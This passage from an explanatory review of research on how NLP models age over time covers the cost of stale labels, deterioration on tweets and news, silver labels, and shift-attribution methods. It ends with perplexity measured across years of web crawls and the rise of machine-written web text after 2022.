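| Names in tweets | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | +10.3 | 2.2 |
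| Truecasing | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 | −3.1 | 1.2 |
| Section classification | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 | −6.0 | 8.4 |
| Sentiment | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | +4.0 | 5.0 |

On tweets, the old model gains ten points, but new labels would add another 2.2, a benefit that its rising score doesn't show. In section classification, the old model loses 6.0 points and new labels add 8.4. In truecasing, it loses 3.1 points and new labels recover only 1.2 of them.

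Simple arithmetic connects the two measures:

change in score = (recent model, latest test − old model, earliest test) − staleness cost

Each of the two models inside the brackets is tested on the period directly after its training period, so the difference between their scores shows how much easier or harder the task has become for a model with up-to-date labels. For tweets the equation is 10.3 = 12.5 − 2.2, for section classification −6.0 = 2.4 − 8.4, and for truecasing −3.1 = −1.9 − 1.2.

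So something other than old labels caused more than half of the drop in truecasing, but it is unclear what. In the same comparison, the score of a model with GloVe vectors rose slightly, from 93.8 to 94.6, so the later sentences are not harder for every model.

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) found a similar effect when the subject changed instead of the date. The average drop in performance stayed small because moves to easier subjects offset moves to harder ones, but the worst drops were much larger.

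The gain on Amazon reviews may also depend on how it is measured. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews of 2014 to 2023, and all the models did worse on future reviews than on reviews from the end of their training period. Holzinger and Colletti weighted the ratings so that a change in the share of bad reviews could not cause this result. An F1 score for negative reviews, by contrast, tends to rise when negative reviews become more common.

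That probably doesn't fully explain Agarwal and Nenkova's gain, because the average F1 over positive and negative reviews also rises, from 81.0 to 84.7. The two studies also use different years, and Holzinger and Colletti could measure the first step after training, which is missing from Agarwal and Nenkova's grid.

### Longer tweets and the jump in 2019

All four RoBERTa taggers with scores for both years score 9.6 to 10.0 points higher on the 2019 tweets than on the 2018 tweets. Without the 2019 row, the deterioration score falls from 3.2 to −0.5, so the finding that old taggers improve on newer tweets depends on that one test year. The adaptation score changes only from 1.4 to 1.6, so the loss from using older training data does not depend on 2019.

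One possible reason for the jump is that Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet from 140 to 280 characters on 7 November 2017 (Gligorić, Częstochowska and colleagues, 2022, *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change*). Agarwal and Nenkova note that the tweets from 2018 are longer and contain more names than earlier ones, which they give as a reason not to rely on one test year. Longer tweets give a tagger more context for each name. When names are more common, the tagger also has fewer chances to produce a false positive for each name it finds.

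The timing does not fit well, though. The longer limit applied throughout 2018, yet the RoBERTa taggers do slightly worse on tweets from 2018 than on tweets from 2017. Gligorić and colleagues found that the use of long tweets on Twitter's website levelled off about six months after the change. On average, about 25% of tweets from the website and 11% of those from phones then exceeded the old limit. The accounts in this corpus may have behaved differently from Twitter as a whole. The number of names in each year's 2,000 tweets rose from 1,262 in 2017 to 1,460 in 2018 and 2,081 in 2019, so the larger increase also came in 2019.

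Cleaner labels may also have helped. Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro reviewed the annotations of the 2019 tweets themselves to minimize errors in their test set. But neither cleaner labels nor longer tweets explain why taggers with GloVe vectors gain only 1.4 to 3.0 points from 2018 to 2019. Those vectors date from 2014 at the latest, so unfamiliar names may have cancelled out part of the gain.

The longer tweet limit could also make the loss from older training labels look larger. Replacing the 2017 labels with 2018 labels accounts for 1.71 of the 2.20 points lost on the 2019 tweets. The 2018 training tweets are closer in length to the test tweets and contain 16% more names. However, older labels also gave worse results before the limit changed. On the 2016 tweets, models trained on 2015 labels scored 2.6 points higher than those trained on 2014 labels.

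Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro studied how much recent labelled data helps a system tag names in tweets. Tweets from years closer to 2019 share more names with the 2019 tweets, and the increase is largest for organisations. With GloVe vectors, a tagger trained on 2014 tweets has an F1 of 41.6 for organisations in the 2019 tweets, compared with 56.3 for one trained on 2018 tweets.

Shared names account for only part of the benefit of training on recent tweets. Among names that do not occur in the training tweets, the GloVe tagger trained on 2014 tweets finds 53.7% and the one trained on 2018 tweets finds 64.4%. Recent tweets therefore seem to teach a tagger the contexts in which new names appear, although their greater length may also contribute to the higher score.

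### What pre-training protects against

Models without pre-training do much worse over time. Agarwal and Nenkova trained a network from random word vectors, using only labelled examples.

| Task | Old model, earliest test | Old model, latest test | Recent model, latest test | Deterioration score | Adaptation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | 21.8 | 10.1 | 23.9 | −6.6 | 6.4 |
| Truecasing | 89.0 | 86.0 | 88.2 | −1.5 | 0.7 |
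| Section classification | 59.7 | 48.0 | 68.6 | −5.7 | 16.7 |
| Sentiment | 41.6 | 37.7 | 59.7 | −0.2 | 9.0 |

The name tagger loses more than half its score on the same 2019 tweets on which RoBERTa scores well. A network of the same general design that starts from GloVe vectors has a deterioration score of −1.3 on this task, so most of the difference comes from the pre-trained vectors. Agarwal and Nenkova suggest that this explains why older studies, many of which used models without pre-training, reported strong deterioration.

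Using a better pre-trained model can also raise scores more than using newer labels. On the 2019 tweets, the GloVe tagger scores 54.1 with labels from 2014 and 63.0 with labels from 2018, while RoBERTa scores 77.8 with the 2014 labels. In section classification, the two changes help about equally. GloVe scores 78.1 with recent labels, and RoBERTa scores 78.2 with the oldest labels.

Agarwal and Nenkova applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the ten differences behind each score to check whether a trend could be due to chance. The test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive ones with those of the negative ones. Across the four pre-trained representations (GloVe, ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa) and the four tasks, 15 of the 16 adaptation scores are significantly above zero, the exception being GloVe in truecasing.

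The deterioration scores are more mixed. All four representations get significantly worse in section classification, and three of them get significantly better on Amazon reviews. None of the changes on tweets is significant. RoBERTa's score of 3.2 on tweets is not significant because three of its ten differences are negative.

These tests are rough. They use scores averaged over three runs, so they leave out the variation between runs, as Agarwal and Nenkova acknowledge. The ten differences are also not independent. In the deterioration score for tweets, for example, four of them involve the 2019 test set, so an unusual 2019 would affect nearly half the sample. A non-significant result therefore does not show that a tagger is stable.

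The text used to pre-train BERT and RoBERTa overlaps in time with every training and test period. The "old" RoBERTa tagger was therefore trained on labels from 2014 but pre-trained on much later news, so its drop in performance on newer text reflects only the age of its labels.

Agarwal and Nenkova argue that the overlap between the pre-training text and the test years probably makes little difference. The pre-training text for GloVe and ELMo ends before the tweets begin, yet neither model shows significant deterioration on them. Both models also do better on the newest Amazon reviews, from 2016 to 2018, which they cannot have seen. Section classification gets worse even though the pre-training text covers the test years.

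This shows that scores can be stable without overlap and unstable with it, but it doesn't measure how much overlap affects them. The four representations also differ in design, size and amount of text. Agarwal and Nenkova say a proper test would pre-train the same model on text from different dates, but they lacked the computing power to do this.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports such a test, using pre-training web text up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each year between the pre-training text and the test data lowers the score by about 0.4 points on average, while each year between the labels and the test data lowers it by 2.8.

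### Silver labels as training data

New labels help on every task, but for names they take a lot of work. Agarwal and Nenkova therefore tried self-labelling, which uses silver labels for training:

1. Train a model on the gold labels from the first period, such as the 2014 tweets.
2. Take the tweets from a later year and discard their gold labels.
3. Run the 2014 model over these tweets and keep its predictions as silver labels.
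4. Train a new model on the 2014 gold labels and the new silver labels together.
5. Test the new model on later tweets with gold labels.

The table gives the adaptation scores, which are average gains over a model with only the oldest gold labels.

| Model and new training data | Names in tweets | Sentiment | Section classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, new gold labels | 1.14 | 4.70 | 9.37 |
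| BERT, old gold plus new silver labels | 2.27 | 1.56 | 1.14 |
| RoBERTa, new gold labels | 1.39 | 2.49 | 5.83 |
| RoBERTa, old gold plus new silver labels | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

For named entity recognition, silver labels appear to beat gold ones, but the models that use silver labels also train on more tweets. The models with new gold labels train on about 1,600 tweets, because the new set replaces the old one and a fifth of it is kept for development. The self-labelled models train on about 1,600 old tweets with gold labels plus 2,000 new ones with silver labels. When Agarwal and Nenkova combined the old and new gold labels, the result was at least as good as self-labelling. Quantity may not explain the whole difference, since BERT already did better with silver labels when it used only a quarter of the silver tweets.

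The benefit has not carried over well to other data. Ushio and colleagues repeated the experiment with tweets from 2019 to 2021, including nearly 90,000 from the test period that the tagger had labelled itself. The tagger scored 64.8 with the old gold labels alone and between 64.2 and 64.5 with the silver ones. Further training on new gold labels raised the score to 66.0.

They found that when the tagger got a name wrong, it usually gave the same wrong answer for that name in other tweets, so training on those labels repeats the mistake. Their gold training set was also almost three times as large as Agarwal and Nenkova's, so extra tweets may have added less.

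Liu, Han and Huang (2026) tested self-labelling on three kinds of document in *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*. The F1 score fell from 52.9 to 52.3 on clinical notes and from 64.5 to 62.4 on European Union laws, and it barely changed on computer-science abstracts. Models with new gold labels scored between 72 and 86 on the same documents.

Even where self-labelling works, its success is not evidence that silver labels make a good test set. Agarwal and Nenkova could tell that the new taggers were better only because they had gold labels to test them on. The tagger that produced the labels that helped BERT scores just 64.7 against the gold labels for 2015. Training can tolerate many such errors as long as the model learns enough from the correct labels.

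If the test set used the 2014 tagger's labels, the same errors would reverse the result. The 2014 tagger would score 100, and the improved tagger would score lower because it would lose points for every mistake it had corrected.

Using a separate model to produce the silver labels would prevent a system from automatically scoring 100 against its own labels, but the system under test may be better than that model. In *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026), small hate-speech classifiers learned from a large language model's labels plus a modest number of human ones, and some became better than the language model at telling hateful posts from others. If the test had used the language model's labels as the correct answers, none of the classifiers could have scored higher than the language model.

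## Eight tasks and the kinds of shift behind their losses

Old labels can lower scores by far more than the one to eight points that RoBERTa lost in Agarwal and Nenkova's experiments. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2022) measured the loss on eight tasks. On the worst of them, a model with five-year-old labels scored about as well as a coin toss, while on another the age of the labels made almost no difference. It is harder to tell what kind of change in the data caused each loss, and the two diagnostics Luu and colleagues used don't detect one important kind.

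### The cost of each year

Luu and colleagues divided each task's labelled data into periods of roughly equal size and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 language model on one period at a time. They tested the models on fixed periods, in more than 500 experiments. Their comparisons include models trained on the same period as the test data and models trained on later periods.

They summarise each task with a temporal degradation (TD) score. If S(a, b) is again the score of a model trained on period a and tested on period b, then

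D(a, b) = S(a, b) − S(b, b) when a is earlier than b

D(a, b) = S(b, b) − S(a, b) when a is later than b

The score for each test period b is the slope of a straight line fitted to D against the training date a. The TD score is the average of these slopes over the test periods.

Suppose that models trained on data from 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2020 score 70, 76, 80 and 78 on a test set from 2018. D is then −10, −4, 0 and 2. The average year is 2017 and the average D is −3, so the slope is

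[(−3)(−7) + (−1)(−1) + (1)(3) + (3)(5)] / [(−3)² + (−1)² + 1² + 3²] = 40 / 20 = 2.

Performance drops by about two points for each year between training and test. D has opposite signs on the two sides of the test year so that the losses on each side don't partly cancel when the line is fitted.

| Task | Text | TD score |
|---|---|---|
| Party of the politician who wrote a tweet | Tweets, 2015–2020 | 7.72 |
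| Publisher of an article (Fox News, *New York Times* or *Washington Post*) | News, 2009–2016 | 5.46 |
| Conference that published an AI paper (AAAI or ICML) | Abstracts, 2009–2020 | 1.79 |
| Summarisation | News, 2009–2016 | 1.38 |
| Framing of an issue (15 options) | News, 2009–2016 | 0.98 |
| Type of a given name | Tweets, 2014–2019 | 0.96 |
| Type of a scientific term | Abstracts, 1980–2016 | 0.67 |
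| Star rating of a review | Yelp, 2013–2019 | 0.26 |

The unit is F1 points for every task except summarisation, which uses Rouge-L. Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a reference summary, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. Luu and colleagues sometimes describe the TD score as a loss per time period, but the published results fit a loss per year much better.

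The correlation between distance in time and loss is highest for politicians' tweets, at 0.98, and lowest for Yelp reviews, at 0.30. Diners complained about cold food and slow service in much the same words in 2019 as in 2013, whereas politicians had moved on to new subjects and opponents.

### Publishers, summaries and frames

The three news tasks have very different TD scores, although their articles cover the same years. The table compares models trained on the earliest and latest periods, which are 2009–2010 and 2015–2016 for news. It also includes the two extreme tasks.

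| Task | Old model, old test | Old model, recent test | Recent model, recent test | Change in old model's score | Staleness cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | 94.1 | 52.4 | 88.2 | −41.7 | 35.8 |
| Summarisation | 36.4 | 29.0 | 31.8 | −7.4 | 2.8 |
| Framing | 27.0 | 26.0 | 33.4 | −1.0 | 7.4 |
| Political party | 91.4 | 48.4 | 78.0 | −43.0 | 29.6 |
| Yelp rating | 58.6 | 58.3 | 58.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

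The publisher classifier loses by far the most of the three. It has to rely on whatever set the three outlets apart in 2009 and 2010, such as favourite topics and turns of phrase, because nothing in an article's meaning makes it a Fox News story. Those habits can change within a few years. A change in an outlet's style doesn't affect which words are people's names, so this result is a poor guide to how fast name taggers lose accuracy.

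Luu and colleagues point out that summarisation's TD score of 1.38 is larger than the gap between the three best systems on the task's public leaderboard. But the score averages losses in both directions. A summariser trained on recent articles loses 8.6 points on old ones, while one trained on old articles loses 2.8 points on recent ones, or about half a point a year. Only the second loss applies to someone running an old summariser on today's news.

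Framing is the angle from which an article presents an issue, such as crime or economics. The old model loses 7.4 points on recent articles, while the recent model loses 3.2 on old articles. The TD score therefore ranks framing below summarisation, even though the old framing model loses more on recent news than the old summarisation model does, both in points and as a share of the achievable score.

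Testing in both directions helps separate the effect of matching dates from the effect of better training data. The recent publisher model scores 71.3 on articles from 2009–2010, well below the old model's 94.1, when it should have scored higher if the recent articles were simply better training data. So the scores depend on how well the training and test dates match, and the recent labels are not better in general.

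### Fixing the test set or fixing the model

Luu and colleagues held the test set fixed and varied the training data because test sets from different periods may differ in difficulty.

Agarwal and Nenkova's main objection to earlier studies is that a fixed test set cannot show that a deployed model deteriorates. They do not mention Luu and colleagues' study, but the objection applies to it too. Luu and colleagues do use more than one test period, which largely avoids the problem of a single unusual test year.

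Summarisation and framing show how much the choice matters. The old summariser's score falls by 7.4 points between the two test periods, but recent labels would recover only 2.8 of them. Even a summariser trained on recent articles scores 4.6 points below the old one's earlier result, so the recent articles are harder to summarise, at least as measured by Rouge-L. The old framing model's score barely changes, but recent labels would add 7.4 points. A publisher that monitored both models' scores would therefore worry more about the summariser, although the framing model would gain more from new labels.

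Testing a fixed model over time shows whether its users are getting worse results than before, but not why, or whether new labels would help. A fixed test set shows how much new labels would help on that text, though it does not show whether users have noticed any decline. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Luu and colleagues use "degradation" for a difference between two models, while Agarwal and Nenkova use "deterioration" for a change in one model.

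### Label frequencies and vocabulary

Neither design shows which kind of shift caused a loss. Luu and colleagues say that changes in language are hard to separate from changes in the task, and they do not try to separate them, but they report two simple diagnostics.

One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label frequencies of two periods. If p(y) and q(y) are the shares of label y in each, it is

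KL = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)].

The divergence is zero when the shares are identical. If the shares of two classes go from 2:1 to 1:2, the divergence is ⅓ ln ½ + ⅔ ln 2, or about 0.23.

A change of this size happened in the political tweets. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. This can lower a score even if the classifier is as good as ever. Suppose it is right on 90% of one party's tweets and 60% of the other's:

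- At 2:1, its accuracy is ⅔ × 90 + ⅓ × 60 = 80%.
- At 1:2, its accuracy is ⅓ × 90 + ⅔ × 60 = 70%.

The ten-point drop comes entirely from the larger share of tweets that were always difficult. Luu and colleagues score classification by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. Macro-F1 also falls in this example, from 76.2 to 69.7.

The reversal still explains little of the real classifier's drop in score. If the shares went from exactly 2:1 to 1:2 and the classifier's accuracy on each party's tweets stayed the same, the reversal would lower a macro-F1 of 91.4 only to about 85, even if all the mistakes were on Democratic tweets. The actual score fell to 48.4, so the tweets, or the relation between tweets and parties, must have changed a great deal.

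Changes in label frequencies also predict the size of the loss poorly across tasks. The frequencies changed markedly for framing, which has a low TD score. The publisher task has the second-highest TD score, even though its label frequencies did not change. Luu and colleagues had sampled the articles so that each outlet had an equal share in every period.

Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022) used the same kind of control throughout *Building for Tomorrow*. They rebalanced the labels in three datasets so that each class had the same share every year, and scores still fell as the gap between training and test years grew. The drop was smaller for book reviews than for social media posts, whose language changes faster.

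The other diagnostic is vocabulary overlap. Luu and colleagues take the 10,000 most frequent words in each period and calculate what percentage two periods share. The correlation between overlap and performance is 0.84 for political tweets, 0.65 to 0.80 for the news tasks and 0.14 for Yelp. These correlations do not show that new words cause the losses. Periods further apart share fewer words, so overlap will correlate with anything else that changes steadily over the years.

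Overlap also leaves out rare words, and many of the names a tagger has to find are rare. For classifying names in tweets by type, the correlation is only 0.51. Overlap would also count *Amazon* as a shared word even if its usual meaning had changed.

Neither diagnostic detects a change in the relation between text and label. A tweet attacking the president was more likely to come from a Republican in 2015, when Barack Obama was in office, and from a Democrat in 2020, when Donald Trump was. If both parties tweeted equally often in both years and used the same words, the divergence would be zero and the overlap 100%, but a classifier that had learned to label criticism of the president as Republican would be wrong in 2020. This change probably accounts for some of the loss on political tweets, although nobody has measured how much.

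This gap is serious because such changes may be common. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that they were the main source of lost performance across a wide range of real datasets.

### Dividing a drop among its causes

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a way to separate these causes. The method compares a model's errors before and after the change, using only the kinds of input that occur in both datasets. If errors on these inputs have increased, the relation between input and label has probably changed.

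The comparison uses a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the old and new datasets, its weight in S is proportional to p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

| | Sport | Business | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of old articles | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Share of new articles | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Share in S | 60% | 40% | 0% |
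| Error rate on old articles | 5% | 15% | – |
| Error rate on new articles | 5% | 25% | 25% |

The overall error rate is 7.5% on the old articles and 20% on the new ones. With the mix of articles in S, it is 9% at the old error rates and 13% at the new ones. The increase of 12.5 points therefore has three parts:

- **A harder mix of familiar articles** adds 1.5 points (7.5% to 9%). Business stories were always harder than sport and now make up more of the familiar material.
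- **A changed relation** adds 4 points (9% to 13%). The classifier makes more mistakes on business stories than before.
- **Unfamiliar articles** add 7 points (13% to 20%). Half the new articles are about health, which the classifier never saw in training.

Each part suggests a different remedy. Giving business stories more weight in the old training data may be enough for the harder mix. The changed relation calls for new labels or for information that the model lacks, and the unfamiliar articles call for labelled health stories.

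Real data does not fall into such clear categories, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. They give the most weight in S to inputs that this classifier cannot confidently assign to either dataset.

Cai and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts from census data whether someone has a job. The model was trained on people in West Virginia and was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between the model's inputs and employment. The researchers had created this change by withholding people's level of education, which is higher in Maryland and affects employment. When they added education to the West Virginia training data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, without any training data from Maryland.

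They also trained two models on samples with too many people aged 25 or under. The first sample included nobody older, and the method correctly attributed most of the loss to unfamiliar people. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. The second sample included some older people, and the part of the loss due to a harder mix was larger. Reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

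Cai and colleagues tested the method on tabular data and satellite images, not on text. Names and topics make news articles from 1996 and 2020 easy to tell apart, so the method would count few of them as shared and might attribute most of a loss to unfamiliar material. It cannot show whether the relation between text and labels has changed for that material, because the old data contains nothing comparable.

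The result also depends on how the inputs are described. In the employment example, the relation had changed only for a model that did not have education as an input. Cai and colleagues found a similar effect with satellite images when they examined a training method designed to make a model represent old and new images similarly. The method reduced the loss from changed inputs but increased the loss from a changed relation, and the model did no better overall.

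Other methods have a similar dependence. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses a method that requires a causal graph, which specifies whether the inputs influence the label or the label influences the inputs. The method divides a drop in performance between changes in P(x) and P(y | x) in the first case, and between changes in P(y) and P(x | y) in the second. A change in P(y | x) alone usually changes both P(y) and P(x | y), so with the wrong graph, the method can attribute a drop caused by one change to two.

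All these methods also need reliable labels for the new data. If the labels come from a model that makes more mistakes on newer text, those mistakes can look like a change in the relation.

### A drop that the new test set creates

Sometimes much of a drop in scores comes from how researchers built the new test set. The best-documented case involves ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used as a standard test of image recognition. Recht and colleagues built a second test set as similar to the original as they could, and models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) show in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that most of this gap came from an error in matching the new set to the original.

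Recht and colleagues had controlled for how easily people recognise each image. They showed each candidate image to about ten people and recorded the share who accepted its label. They then chose new images so that these shares had the same distribution as in the original test set.

But ten people give only a rough estimate. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching fair coins with rigged ones that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that came up heads each time, those coins have the same record as the rigged ones but will still land heads only about half the time in later flips. The candidate photographs came from a pool with more unclear images than ImageNet, so their high acceptance shares were more likely to be due to chance.

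Engstrom and colleagues use a simplified model to work out how much of the lower-quality pool remains in the new set. With n people per image, the intended distribution makes up n / (n + α + β) of the new set, where α and β describe the spread of quality in the pool. If α and β are both 2, ten people per image give 10/14, so about 29% of the new set still follows the unfiltered pool's distribution. With 40 people per image, about 9% does.

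Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new people. On average, 85.2% accepted the label for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. The earlier estimates, 71% and 73%, had put the new images slightly ahead. After they corrected for the bias, the drop in model accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to an estimated 3.6, plus or minus 1.5.

Liu and Ritter's set of 2020 news does not have this flaw, since they did not match articles on a noisy estimate of difficulty. Someone who tried to improve on their design by matching old and new articles on estimated difficulty could introduce it, unless the estimates were precise or the analysis corrected for their noise.

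### Recent text without recent labels

If old labels cause the loss, the obvious remedy is to label new text, but labelling is expensive. Unlabelled text is nearly free, so several groups have tried continued pre-training, in which a pre-trained model trains on recent unlabelled text before fine-tuning on the old labels. Continued pre-training has generally helped much less than new labels.

Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) ran the first careful test, in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*. They collected Reddit comments for each of the 36 months from March 2017 to February 2020. The task was to tell which of five political forums a comment came from. For continued pre-training, they used sets of a million comments from two news forums, either from a single month or spread over all 36. They varied the dates of the labelled comments in the same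 way. The table gives the average macro-F1 with 20,000 labelled comments.

| Continued pre-training | Labels from all months | Labels from the test month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| News comments from all months | 43.8 | 46.0 |
| News comments from the test month | 43.8 | 46.1 |

Labels from the test month add about 2.2 points. Extra pre-training adds about 0.6 points, almost regardless of whether the text comes from the test month. With only 2,000 labelled comments, extra pre-training adds more, about three points, and the date of the text still hardly matters.

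Models trained on the right month's comments did become about 1% better at predicting hidden words in that month's political comments than models trained on all months. Röttger and Pierrehumbert found that proper nouns made up under 5% of the hidden words but accounted for 37% of the gain, mostly because of names in the news. One was Brett Kavanaugh, whose appointment to the US Supreme Court dominated discussion in autumn 2018. But all five forums discussed him, so his name did little to distinguish them. The forums differed in what they said about such people, and the models did not learn those differences from comments on general news forums.

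Luu and colleagues repeated the comparison on their eight tasks. The table shows scores on the latest test period for six of them. The middle two columns are for models trained with old labels and continued pre-training on unlabelled text from the earliest or latest period.

| Task | Old labels only | Old labels, old text | Old labels, recent text | Recent labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political party | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 78.0 |
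| Publisher | 52.4 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 88.2 |
| Summarisation | 29.0 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 31.8 |
| Framing | 26.0 | 31.8 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Type of name in tweets | 68.9 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| AI conference | 72.0 | 68.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 |

Recent text recovers 2.4 of the 29.6 points lost on political tweets and 1.1 of the 35.8 lost on publishers. For framing, it appears to recover more than half the loss, but old text recovers more, so the model benefits from more news text regardless of its date. The same is true for scientific terms, where old text raises the score from 57.2 to 66.4 and recent text to 66.8.

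The conference task is an exception, with recent text helping as much as recent labels. But the large gain from recent text with old labels is hard to interpret, because recent text lowers the score from 85.0 to 79.4 when the labels are also recent.

Agarwal and Nenkova fine-tuned a name tagger on the oldest tweets, continued its pre-training on newer tweets, and then fine-tuned it on the oldest tweets again. This raised BERT's F1 by 0.84 on average but lowered RoBERTa's by the same amount, whereas new gold labels improved both. A single year of their tweets is very little text for pre-training.

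These experiments probably understate how much recent text would help a model that had never been trained on any. As Agarwal and Nenkova point out, BERT's original pre-training text already overlapped in time with the Reddit comments, so there was less left to learn. Newer text clearly helped Liu and Ritter's ELMo tagger, which they had pre-trained from scratch. Its task was to find names, and having new names in the pre-training text helps much more with that than with guessing which forum or newspaper a text came from.

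## Language models trained or updated year by year

Every measurement so far has needed labelled text, but researchers can also measure ageing by testing how well a language model predicts unlabelled text of a known date. The right answers are the words in the text, so neither human annotators nor a silver annotator can introduce mistakes. An older model predicts new text worse than a recently trained one does, and the gap widens with the years. It is less clear how much this affects performance on tasks such as finding names.

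### Loss and perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln P over the text, where P is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the last token is the surname of a new politician, and an older model gives it a probability of 1/1,000, the loss rises to 3.00 and the perplexity to 20. Unfamiliar names are much rarer in real text, so the differences between models are far smaller. A loss that is higher by 0.10 means a perplexity about 10% higher.

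Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) set the pattern for this kind of test in *Mind the Gap*. They trained one model on news up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of news running to the end of 2019, then tested both on the same articles from 2018 and 2019. The older model's perplexity was 6% higher (22.45 against 21.11). On a larger news collection, where far more of the newer model's training text came from the test years, it was 16% higher. The gap grew over the two years, fastest for proper nouns and numbers, and it grew just as quickly for a model with 60% more parameters. They compared two models on each month because a single model's perplexity also rises in months with longer documents.

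### One model for every year of the web

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, extended this comparison to every pair of training and test years. They used three collections of Common Crawl web pages filtered for training language models: FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013–2024). For each year of each collection, they trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens and tested it on every year of the same collection.

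If L(s, t) is the loss of the model trained on year s and tested on year t, the excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Luu and colleagues made the same comparison with labelled data, but here a positive number means a worse result. Suppose the 2014 model has a loss of 3.20 on pages from 2014 and 3.10 on pages from 2020, while the 2020 model has a loss of 3.00 on the 2020 pages. The 2014 model's loss is lower on the 2020 pages because they are easier to predict, but its excess loss on them is 0.10 (3.10 − 3.00).

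In all three collections, excess loss is lowest between neighbouring years and rises smoothly as the years get further apart. Thomas and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so their grid does not show how much the results vary between runs. However, chance is very unlikely to have produced the same smooth rise in all three.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained 3-billion-parameter models with cut-off dates about two years apart, each on all the web text available by its cut-off. They compared these older models with one trained on text up to July 2024. On pages from after their cut-off dates, the older models had an average loss 0.163 higher than the 2024 model's, which is a perplexity about 18% higher. Their perplexity was 11% higher on news sites and 7% higher on Wikipedia. The 2024 model had also trained on more tokens, but that probably explains little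 of the gap, because the older models performed about as well as the 2024 model on pages from before their cut-off dates.

### Predicting later text and predicting earlier text

Thomas and colleagues also compared the two directions for each pair of years. Excess loss is higher when a model is trained on the earlier year and tested on the later one than when the years are swapped. They remark only that this fits the one-way nature of time.

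Röttger and Pierrehumbert found the same asymmetry in Reddit comments. Their model adapted to April 2017 had 5.7% higher perplexity than a control model on comments from December 2019, but the model adapted to December 2019 had only 2.0% higher perplexity than the control on comments from April 2017. They offer a more specific reason, which is that words for topics in the news tend to appear in a burst and then fade slowly. A distinctive fragment of Brett Kavanaugh's surname occurred in no names in the 2017 test comments, then in 107 of 5,000 comments in September 2018, and still occasionally in 2019. Later training text therefore includes many of the earlier names, but earlier training text includes none of the names that were yet to appear.

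The way loss works adds to the effect. Suppose a name makes up one word in 100,000 in early text and one in 1,000 in later text, and each model has learned the rate for its own period exactly. The early model's excess loss on the later text is

0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.00001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.99999) ≈ 0.0036.

In the other direction it is about 0.0009, a quarter as much. A model is penalized less for expecting a name that rarely appears than for meeting one it thought almost impossible. If names vanished as abruptly as they arrived, these penalties would balance out over many names, so the asymmetry depends on names fading slowly.

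Web crawls have another source of asymmetry, which Thomas and colleagues do not discuss. A 2023 crawl still contains pages written in 2013, but no crawl contains pages written after it was made. Li and colleagues note that newer crawls can include outdated text. This asymmetry cannot explain the Reddit result, because each Reddit comment has its own date.

The crawls also differ in the sites they cover. In 2017, Common Crawl expanded its coverage, and the number of distinct hosts doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two collections. Subtracting L(t, t) corrects for how hard a year's pages are to predict, but not for this change of sources. A model trained on pages from 2015 may do badly on pages from 2018 partly because the two sets come from different kinds of site. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) gives another example of the effect of sources. Its models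 were trained forward in time from 1999, and their loss fell markedly when Common Crawl text entered the training data in 2013. The excess loss on web pages therefore reflects changes in the sources as well as how fast the language or the news changes.

### Machine-written pages after 2022

Some of the newest web text comes from language models. Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-text detector over FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. The average probability it assigned to machine authorship was flat until the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, then rose sharply. Four expressions typical of chatbots, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", became more frequent at the same time. Two separate measures rising from the same date are good evidence of a real increase in machine-written text, although the detector's average is not the share of machine-written pages, because the detector can be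 wrong about any page.

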